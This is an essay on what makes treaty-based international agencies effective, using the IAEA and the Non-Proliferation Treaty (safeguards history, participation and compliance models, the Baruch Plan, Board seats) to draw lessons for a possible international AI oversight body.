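# What makes a treaty-based international agency effective, and what that implies for AI oversight

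## Where an international agency's authority comes from and why states join

An international agency is a permanent organisation that states set up by agreement to do a job that crosses borders, such as inspecting nuclear plants or setting safety rules for aircraft. It has a staff, a budget and governing bodies on which its member states sit, but no territory or police. It has only the powers that states have agreed to give it, and it can use them only on the states that have agreed. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

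Many people now want a comparable body for artificial intelligence. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, ranging from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce restrictions. The review also notes that states now often extend existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements. An AI agency's inspectors could enter a data centre only if the host state had agreed to admit them. The agency would have little to inspect if it lacked the few states whose companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Anyone judging a proposal for such an agency therefore needs to know which treaty would give it authority and what would persuade those few states to join and remain.

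### Three legal layers

An inspection can draw its authority from three legal instruments. The statute creates the agency and lists its organs and powers. The underlying treaty obliges states to do, or refrain from, whatever the agency checks. An inspection agreement between the agency and one state sets out what inspectors may see there. Some agencies have their statute and underlying treaty in one text. In the nuclear field all three are separate, which makes it easy to see what each contributes.

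The IAEA Statute (1956), which entered into force on 29 July 1957, does not forbid any state from building nuclear weapons. Article III authorises the agency to apply safeguards (material accounts, seals, cameras and inspections) to projects that it assists or supervises, and to other nuclear activities only when the states concerned request it. The article also requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". A state can therefore join the agency and vote in its General Conference without ever receiving a safeguards inspector.

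The duty to stay free of nuclear weapons came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Article III obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards under it. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the general safeguards rules that the agency drew up in the 1960s. Those rules bind a state only once a safeguards agreement enters into force, and only so far as the agreement incorporates them. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force from 15 May 1974, opens by citing Iran's duty under Article III of the NPT. The treaty obliged Iran to conclude this agreement, which was the source of the inspectors' right of entry.

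States take on treaty duties in steps. A signature shows that a government accepts the text. The state then consents to the obligations by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, usually once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it. A state bound by the treaty is called a party, and any other state is a non-party with no obligations under it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) calls this need for consent the most basic principle of international law.

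But a state that consents to a treaty can end up bound by more than it expected. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose governing board had the power to interpret the founding agreement and used it to decide that loans could depend on the borrower's economic performance. Other treaties let a special majority of the parties change technical rules for everyone, often with a right to opt out.

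Parties can usually also leave. The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed withdrawal at short notice if "extraordinary events" put a party's "supreme interests" in jeopardy. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. Leaving in this way is legal, no matter how much it weakens the arrangement.

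The need for consent also explains why most agencies report violations but cannot punish them. Few governments would ratify a statute that let foreign officials fine them or close their plants. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to their superiors, and the agency notifies the United Nations Security Council of matters within the Council's competence. By itself, the agency can mostly just withdraw what it gives, by suspending assistance, recalling materials or suspending a member's rights. Under the rules in the NPT Briefing Book, it may not even ask a state to stop building or running a nuclear facility unless its Board explicitly decides to do so. The Security Council can order sanctions, but states may still disobey it. Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate fully with the IAEA, but Iran did not comply with most of their provisions,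 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

### Participation, compliance and effectiveness

Participation means joining an agreement and staying in it. Compliance means doing what the agreement requires. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that the agreement causes, compared with what would have happened without it. An agreement can have one of these without the others. Chayes and Chayes recall that the parties to the international whaling convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

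The United Nations climate convention did not require any country to cut emissions. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) notes that only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had stayed out of it, and that compliance was perfect. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries, but the United States declined to ratify it. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 was emitting about 30% more than its limit for 2008–12 would allow.

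Non-binding instruments can win universal support even more easily. In 2010 all 193 member states of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code meant to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from places where they are scarce. By 2012 only 37 reported having taken steps to implement it. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* (Tam, Edge and Hoffman, 2016) reports a survey, conducted four years after the code's adoption, of people who worked on recruitment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Respondents reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code. This evidence is weak, because only 44 of the 393 people approached replied and the survey recorded their impressions. But it is consistent with 2013 data showing that the number of doctors from sub-Saharan African medical schools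 joining the American workforce was still growing by 5.4% a year.

Barrett argues that a climate treaty must secure participation, compliance and substantial change together, and that attempts to fix one tend to create problems with the others. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan would not ratify it without generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. Granting that credit raised participation but reduced the treaty's effect. Stiffer penalties can also reduce a treaty's effect, because parties that fear them may weaken the obligations.

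### When a state joins

The main obstacle to participation is free riding, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 states can refrain from a harmful activity, and that each state that refrains gives up 7 units but provides a benefit of 1 unit to every state, itself included. If all of them refrain, each ends up with 100 − 7 = 93 units. But a state loses 7 units by refraining and gets only 1 back from its own restraint, so it is 6 units better off not refraining, whatever the others do. If every government reasons this way, nobody refrains and everyone gets zero.

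A government can break this deadlock within its own country by passing a law, but nobody can do that between countries, so an international agreement has to be in its members' own interests to keep. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examined two models of agreements under that constraint, and in both the agreements could do little to improve the outcome.

Two things can change a state's calculation. One is the exclusion cost, which is what a state loses by staying outside, such as trade, supplies, market access or standing. The other is benefit sharing: money, technology or assistance that states receive because they take part. Let C be the net cost of joining (6 in the example), B the benefit sharing and X the exclusion cost. A state joins when

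C − B < X

or in words, when the net cost of joining, minus benefit sharing, is below the exclusion cost. The exclusion cost often grows with membership, because an outsider loses business with each state that joins. Say that it is 0.2 units per existing member. Joining then breaks even at 30 members, where 0.2 × 30 = 6, and pays beyond that. A payment of 2 units to the joining state lowers the break-even point to 20 members.

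| Existing members | Exclusion cost | Gain from joining without payment | Gain from joining with a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 20 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The break-even number is a tipping point. Until membership passes it, outsiders stay out and members have reason to leave. After that, each new member raises the exclusion cost for the states still outside, and membership climbs towards 100. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude more cautiously, in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, that linking trade to a global public good, a benefit that reaches states whether or not they pay for it, produces at best a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what enough others are doing. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes such a tipping point under the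 Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as the market open to non-parties shrank.

When membership has a tipping point, paying some states to join early can bring in the rest. Once 20 states have joined, the treaty's backers could pay the next ten or so a little over 2 units each, and the remaining states would then join unpaid. The rule on entry into force can also help. If a treaty takes effect only after 40 ratifications, a government can ratify early without the risk of being bound by a treaty with only five members.

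Such a threshold can keep some states in a treaty even when they would lose nothing by being excluded. If the treaty in the 100-state example takes effect at eight ratifications, each of the eight gets 8 − 7 = 1 unit. If any of them refuses, the treaty fails and that state loses its unit, so all eight have a reason to stay in. The other 92 states get 8 units each without contributing. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) likewise finds that a minimum number of signatories can sustain a partial coalition despite free riding. A threshold of 100 would prevent free riding, but it would also let any single state block the treaty.

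Another difficulty arises when members must themselves penalize states that stay out. Barrett points out that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that trade restrictions supporting a treaty that outsiders consider unfair may provoke retaliation.

### When a member complies

Once inside, a state may still be tempted to cheat. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and L the loss that follows detection. The state complies when

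G < p × L

that is, when the gain from cheating is below the chance of detection times the loss that follows. Suppose cheating gains 5 units and detection costs 8. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the expected loss is 0.5 × 8 = 4 and cheating pays. If they catch 70%, the expected loss is 5.6 and it does not. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%.

Inspectors can raise p, but L depends largely on other states. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that these broke its rules. The WTO's remedy was to let the European Union respond with its own tariffs, not to fine the United States. The EU chose politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, and a starting date less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin. The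 Kyoto Protocol's penalty was much weaker. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, but the limit for that period needed the country's own approval. Barrett says such a penalty does not deter because the offender must impose it on itself.

Because members can withdraw, compliance can depend on how much membership is worth. A member facing punishment can leave instead, and if the punishment ends when it leaves, the most it can lose is the value of membership. In the example, with 40 members and a payment of 2 units, membership is worth 4 units. The threatened loss of 8 therefore falls to 4, so a member that gains 5 by cheating still benefits even if it is certain to be caught. Membership is worth 8 units only when there are 60 members. This is one reason trade restrictions, if a treaty uses them, need to apply to states that stay out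 or leave as well as to those that cheat.

### Management or enforcement

Scholars disagree about how often states weigh up cheating in this way. Chayes and Chayes, leading members of what was later called the managerial school, think it is rare because governments negotiate for years to get a treaty that suits them, their bureaucracies then follow the rules by routine, and officials feel some obligation to keep commitments. They acknowledge that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply. It is a working assumption, as is the realist claim that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests.

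Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches come not from defiance but from ambiguous treaty language, states' lack of means to do what they promised, and the time economic change takes. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries without the expertise to collect the data. Because economic change is slow, a state can also look like a violator when it is on its way to complying. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work tolerably well although the average driver exceeds them. They favour technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

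The most striking case offered for the managerial view is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of national territory, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the case only partly supports the managerial view, because the United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, which looks much like a penalty.

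Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the best-known reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what it proves. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut back on orchestra rehearsals. She finds that its orchestras make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may choose treaties that they can keep without effort. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for instance, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40%.

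Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more profitable and so need stronger punishment. In their example, two states each start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by suspending cooperation. To sustain a 5% cut, the threatened suspension must last two periods. Even the threat of ending cooperation for good sustains a cut of only about 37%. The punishment must at least cancel out what the cheating state gained, but it need not match the harm done to others.

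They also point to violations that a lack of capacity or unclear rules cannot explain. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. In international fisheries, developed states could have monitored their fleets but saw little reason to while others were likely to ignore the rules.

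Their evidence has gaps. Measuring a treaty's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it, and they concede that their estimates are crude. They also hesitate to count deep arms treaties that had no enforcement provisions, because the Soviet system they would use for comparison no longer exists. That is a weak reason to discount the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

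Much of the disagreement depends on the size of G, the gain from a violation. A state that cannot count its chemicals gains almost nothing by failing to report them, so a heavier penalty would change little, while training and money would help. Such help would not stop a navy that wants a bigger ship than the treaty allows. Both schools favour transparency, but Chayes and Chayes expect the likelihood of discovery to deter a deliberate violator even without sanctions, whereas Downs and colleagues hold that discovery matters because of the reaction it provokes. The compliance condition mostly supports Downs and colleagues, because if discovery brings no loss (L is zero), then p times L is zero however likely discovery is. Inspection alone can deter only where discovery removes the gain, as when rivals learn of a secret weapons programme early enough to match it.

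## The International Atomic Energy Agency before and after the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the IAEA's first years, its inspectors could visit only a few small plants, and a government could avoid inspection by not asking for the agency's help. The NPT, in force from 1970, obliged each party without nuclear weapons to open all its civilian nuclear material to inspection. The safeguards article of the IAEA's statute had not changed since the agency's first years. States settled on this combination two decades after a far more ambitious plan had failed.

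### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada, to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had about half a dozen. Its proposal drew on a report that Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, issued that March. They thought inspection alone would fail because, even if every country renounced the bomb and admitted inspectors, a government could still turn its civilian plants to making weapons. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that a government could easily convert.

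Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He added a demand that punishment for violators be certain and that the permanent members of the Security Council be unable to veto it. Acheson and Lilienthal had not mentioned punishment because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the history pages of OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the Soviet Union found the loss of the veto especially distasteful because the veto had been a major condition of its joining the United Nations the year before.

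The Soviet Union found the order of steps just as hard to accept. The authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, which would bring foreigners into the Soviet Union early, while the United States would give up its weapons last. The Soviet government relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret for protection against atomic attack. Five days after Baruch spoke, its delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. All states would ban the bomb, destroy existing bombs within three months and enforce the ban on themselves through national law. The United States would have disarmed with no way to check on other states.

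The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, from late 1946. Molotov had publicly condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. When the Americans pointed out that the Soviet proposals lacked any international control, he and Stalin added inspection to them. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, so a softer clause on the veto might have changed nothing. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect.

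The joining condition from the previous section easily explains the refusal. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme early, in return for benefits that would come late and depended on American good faith. It lost little by staying outside, since its scientists started up their first reactor in the week before the vote. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to read the episode as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work it reviews, argue that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

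In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed something closer to the present system, which Goldschmidt considers very similar to the NPT. Plants would stay in national hands, and an international commission would periodically inspect them, check their accounts, investigate suspected violations and recommend action to the Security Council. But the Western experts on the UN Atomic Energy Commission were by then convinced that nuclear plants were too dangerous to leave to governments, and the majority rejected the proposal. By the time states accepted a similar scheme in 1968, five of them had nuclear weapons.

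### Inspection by invitation

In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in a much reduced form. The United States and the Soviet Union would hand over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, until neither had enough left for a knock-out blow. But the agency's statute let members supply as much material as they thought advisable, or none. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the statute and was a senior IAEA official until 1981, writes in *Looking back* that the agency was to have four main tasks and that by 1957 it had no prospect of carrying out any of them soon.

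Where the agency did assist a project, its rights were broad. Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. The agency may also examine reactor designs and demand operating records. But these rights covered only the assisted project. If a state built a second reactor beside an inspected one and got the fuel elsewhere, it had no duty to report that reactor to the IAEA.

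The clause of the IAEA's statute that later mattered most lets any member invite safeguards on its own plants. The United States got the Thai delegation to propose it at the conference that adopted the statute. In the IAEA Bulletin (1997), Fischer recalls that most of those present attributed the proposal to American naivety, because they could not imagine a nation inflicting inspectors on itself. The IAEA now inspects the parties to the NPT under this clause, because the treaty obliges them to request safeguards.

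Until then the agency received few requests, and its first rules imposed few obligations on the states that made them. The agency published the rules in 1961 as INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"), despite strong opposition from the Soviet Union, India and some other developing countries. IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) applied only to reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, their nuclear material and small research facilities. It exempted most reactors under 3 megawatts, and stocks of up to ten tonnes of natural uranium or 200 grams of plutonium. A state with no more than a kilogram of plutonium had to file one report a year and received no routine inspections. The agency needed the host government's consent to each inspector, although the statute required only consultation. It also had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, and the government chose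 the inspector's route and means of travel.

In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position and strongly supported safeguards. The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, extended its safeguards rules to large reactors in February 1964 and replaced them with INFCIRC/66 in September 1965. By 1968, after two extensions, the new rules also covered plants that make reactor fuel and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. They did not cover enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, because no state without nuclear weapons had such a plant yet.

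INFCIRC/66 covered more kinds of plant, but a state still usually accepted safeguards only on particular facilities or shipments, which it promised not to use for any military purpose. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and more countries were mastering the technology. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, judges that safeguards on individual plants and fuel supplies were clearly inadequate to deter the spread of nuclear weapons.

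### The terms of the treaty

The NPT divides its parties into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA, reproduces the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Four of the treaty's eleven articles do most to determine what the IAEA may do and why states would join.

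Article III of the treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever these are under its control. The safeguards serve only to verify that the state does not divert nuclear energy to explosives. The state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day it joins if that is later. The agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

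The same article bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissile material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. States that never signed must therefore accept some inspection to buy these goods from a party. For many years, however, suppliers took the clause to require safeguards only on the material in the sale and what the buyer produced with it. Under that reading, a non-party could import an inspected reactor and run an uninspected weapons programme elsewhere.

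Article IV contains the main reward. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others must do so, with particular regard to developing regions. The article sets no limit on enrichment or reprocessing, although either can bring a state close to a bomb. A government can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a weapon while complying with the treaty, as long as it declares the material and admits inspectors.

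Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and assigns no agency to check progress. The treaty requires inspections only to verify that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their side of the bargain.

Article X contains the same kind of withdrawal clause as the ABM Treaty. A party must give three months' notice and tell the other parties and the Security Council which extraordinary events have led it to leave, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Leaving ends inspections under the standard safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the treaty. Article X also provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

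The treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. A smaller state could therefore ratify early without being bound before both superpowers were. France and China did not join until 1992, but their absence did not delay the treaty.

### From declaration to Board report

Article III left the details of inspection to agreements between each state and the IAEA. In 1971 the agency completed a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, and it published the corrected text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

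1. The state sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The IAEA compiles an inventory from it.
2. The state describes the design of each facility and how material flows through it. The two sides divide the facility into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and agree on "strategic points" where inspectors may measure and observe.
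3. Inspectors check the initial report in ad hoc inspections. Until the two sides have settled the strategic points, inspectors may go wherever the report or these visits indicate that nuclear material is present.
4. The state reports changes in its stocks monthly and sends a full balance after each stocktaking.
5. In routine inspections, inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, take measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to make sure that nobody has moved material between visits. They may go only to the strategic points.
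6. The IAEA calculates how much material is missing from each zone and sends the state its conclusions.
7. If the state's information is inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection at other locations. It must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay.
8. The Director General reports unresolved problems to the Board, which may inform all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

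The sixth step is to calculate the material unaccounted for, which equals the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, minus what inspectors find at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, its books should show 105 kg. If a stocktaking finds 103 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. This need not mean theft, because every measurement has some error, and the agency must state the limits of accuracy along with the result. If the error could be as large as 3 kg, it could explain the whole difference. But the plant could also lose 2 kg to a bomb programme without the accounts revealing it.

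Under the eighth step, the Board needs to find only that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", not that a state has diverted material. A government that hides its records therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the lack of evidence against it, though the Board must give it every reasonable chance to offer reassurance.

INFCIRC/153 widened the agency's reach but restricted inspectors more tightly at each plant by capping the days they could spend there. For a reactor, the ceiling was 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, it was 30 × √E inspector-days a year, but never below 450. E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in units that count a kilogram of plutonium as one. A plant with an E of 400 could therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and a plant with an E four times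 as large only 1,200.

| Rules | What they covered | What brought a plant under them | Limits on inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 (1961) | Reactors under 100 megawatts and small research facilities | IAEA assistance or a state's request | At least a week's notice; host government chose the route |
| INFCIRC/66 (1965–68) | Reactors of any size, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants | IAEA assistance or a request from one or more states | No limit on access within a plant; inspection of larger reactors at any time |
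| INFCIRC/153 (1971) | All nuclear material in peaceful activities, after mining and ore processing | The duty in Article III of the NPT | Routine access only to strategic points; yearly ceilings on inspection |

In his IAEA Bulletin article, Fischer complains that the system led to an obsession with unaccounted-for material in declared plants. A government that wanted a bomb would more probably build a secret plant than gather plutonium bit by bit from an inspected one. He argues that the rules did not confine the agency to declared material, since the agreements covered all material and allowed special inspections. In practice, though, inspectors stayed in declared places, and nobody expected governments to let them search a country for others. Iraq's secret programme exposed this weakness in 1991, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a further model agreement, to address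 it.

### What states got for joining

Access to fuel and reactors was the oldest inducement to accept safeguards. In 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share peaceful nuclear technology only under effective safeguards. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), Western European governments in the 1950s expected nuclear power to free them from dependence on Arab oil, but they needed American fuel and technology to begin. They therefore gave Euratom, their joint nuclear organisation, a safeguards system that met American demands.

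The NPT made this practice of a few suppliers a duty for every exporting party, but the narrow reading of Article III still allowed states outside the treaty to buy. In 1974 India, a non-party, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. A state outside the treaty then had to accept the treaty's level of inspection or do without most foreign supply, so it had much less to gain by staying out. The group weakened this rule in 2008 by exempting India, which showed that a state with a large enough market could negotiate an exception.

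Help from the IAEA itself was a weaker reason to sign the NPT. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the agency's support for peaceful nuclear energy as an example of benefits that encourage participation. Most of this support has gone to small projects using radioisotopes and radiation, not to nuclear power. Under the agency's statute, any member can apply for it, including a state that has never joined the NPT, so the support rewards IAEA membership more directly than acceptance of the treaty.

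Security mattered more to several states that could have built a bomb. A common explanation for the restraint of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and many NATO members is that the United States promised to defend them. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, finds the evidence for this mixed. The political scientist Etel Solingen found little correlation between how reliable the American guarantee seemed and how interested Japan was in nuclear weapons. She also noted that superpower commitments did not stop Iraq, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan from pursuing them. Potter does not consider her evidence conclusive, but he finds it intriguing that the few relevant quantitative studies generally agree with her. A guarantee may well make it easier for a state to give up the bomb without being enough to make it do so.

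Both superpowers wanted the NPT. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 they began looking for common ground on nuclear arms, and neither gained from having more nuclear states, so a government that wanted to stay out of the treaty could not easily play one against the other. The clearest examples of outside pressure in Potter's essay come from the 1990s, when Ukraine and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. Ukrainian officials recognised, with American encouragement, that access to foreign capital and technology depended on their nuclear policy. The United States told Kazakhstan that the future of its civilian nuclear programme depended on giving up the weapons, and Kazakhstan's leaders were receptive. The NPT itself was at most a secondary influence in both countries.

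Joining the treaty also gives a state some assurance about its neighbours. A government that would rather not build a bomb may still do so if it suspects that the country next door is building one. The treaty lets both give up the option together, and inspection gives each some evidence that the other has kept its word. Argentina and Brazil went further and set up a joint agency through which each inspects the other's plants. This incentive to join grows as more of a state's rivals join and disappears if its main rival stays out, so Pakistan has little to gain by joining without India.

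Potter reports a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, which found that states with few enemies, or for which a bomb would have been technically or economically difficult, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty sooner than states with more to give up. By 2010 only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it. Early participation exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because many of the first parties were promising not to do something they were unlikely to do anyway. Solingen concludes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had mostly chosen to stay non-nuclear before they ratified. But American intelligence in 1957 thought that Sweden would probably produce its first weapons around 1961, and far fewer states have the bomb today than many forecasters expected. The treaty may have helped to keep the number low, but it cannot explain the restraint of states that had decided against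 the bomb before 1968.

### West Germany and Japan

West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 but ratified it only in May 1975. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976. Both had large civilian nuclear programmes, and their membership was more important to the treaty than that of most early members.

During the negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the plan to require safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, because they disliked being inspected when their competitors would not be. An inspected German or Japanese reactor builder would bear costs and risk exposing trade secrets, while an American one would not. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the United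 States decided to accept safeguards at home because of this dispute. The American offer answered part of the complaint, though it did not make the two sides equal. The United States did not sign the agreement until November 1977, more than a year after Japan had ratified the treaty, and the agreement entered into force in December 1980.

The leading industrial states also objected that the inspection rules in INFCIRC/66 left too much to the discretion of the IAEA's staff and allowed too many inspections. Their objections led to the strategic points and yearly ceilings in INFCIRC/153. This model agreement also requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering a state's economic development.

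West Germany had a further difficulty, because Euratom already inspected its plants. When Euratom's member states signed the NPT, they stated that the treaty's safeguards must not affect their rights and obligations under Euratom. This condition appears in the preamble of the resulting agreement, which Law Insider reproduces. The agreement took six years to negotiate and bring into force.

These concessions brought in West Germany and Japan, two of the states that mattered most, but every other party benefited too. Inspectors in Iraq therefore worked under rules that industrial democracies had shaped to protect their own companies. The forest credits in the Kyoto Protocol were a similar concession. The loss of effectiveness was harder to see at the time in the nuclear case, because West Germany and Japan were not the states most likely to cheat.

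South Africa had a stronger reason to hesitate than either of them. It had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty and could not join while it intended to keep them. It joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, after the government had decided it no longer needed the weapons and had dismantled them. Trade secrets and inspection ceilings had little to do with the delay.

### The complaint that the bargain is unequal

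Many non-nuclear-weapon states regard the treaty as unfair, and its text supports that view. Five states may keep their weapons because they tested one before a certain date. The other parties must admit inspectors, while the five are only required to negotiate in good faith. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the treaty. Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the IAEA's Board, wrote of the NPT's "fundamental discriminatory aspects", though he also regretted that states had not agreed on something like it in 1948.

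Defenders of the treaty reply that a non-nuclear-weapon state should compare it with having no treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states would still have their weapons, and the state's neighbours might have them too. In return for its restraint, the state gets mainly the restraint of other states like itself, which inspectors can verify, along with access to civilian technology. When the parties had the chance to reconsider the treaty in 1995, they extended it indefinitely.

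This reply explains why a state may stay in a treaty it considers unfair, but it does not remove the grievance. The indefinite extension also deprived the non-nuclear-weapon states of a means of pressure, since they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if disarmament stalls. Potter counts the disregard of commitments made at the 1995 and 2000 conferences among the strains on the treaty, along with several member states' doubts about its value for their security. The voluntary inspections in nuclear-weapon states address only the commercial side of the complaint. They can find little of military importance, because a state that may lawfully make weapons does not need to divert civilian material to make them.

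The inequality also makes it harder for the IAEA to persuade states to accept new inspection duties, such as those in the Additional Protocol, because the five nuclear-weapon states can exempt themselves from most of them. Fischer thought in 1997 that the five's readiness to apply the Protocol at home would be an important factor in whether other states accepted it.

### Seats on the Board

The IAEA also gives states with advanced nuclear programmes a privileged place in its governance. Its Board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced state in that region. Designated states currently hold 13 seats. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members,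 taking regional balance into account.

Designated and elected states differ more in how long they can stay on the Board than in voting power. Every governor has one vote, and the 13 designated states are five short of a majority. But an elected state serves for two years and cannot be re-elected to the same category of seat for the following term. The Board can designate the same advanced states year after year, which gives them experience and continuity that the others lack. The NPT makes a seat more valuable, because an amendment to the treaty cannot enter into force until all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that was on the Board when the amendment was proposed have ratified it.

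The privilege gives the states with the most to inspect some control over the inspectors, which makes safeguards easier for them to accept. It also means the states the agency most needs to watch may help judge their own cases. Wasil and colleagues expect an AI body to face the same choice between representing the world and acknowledging the leading AI powers.

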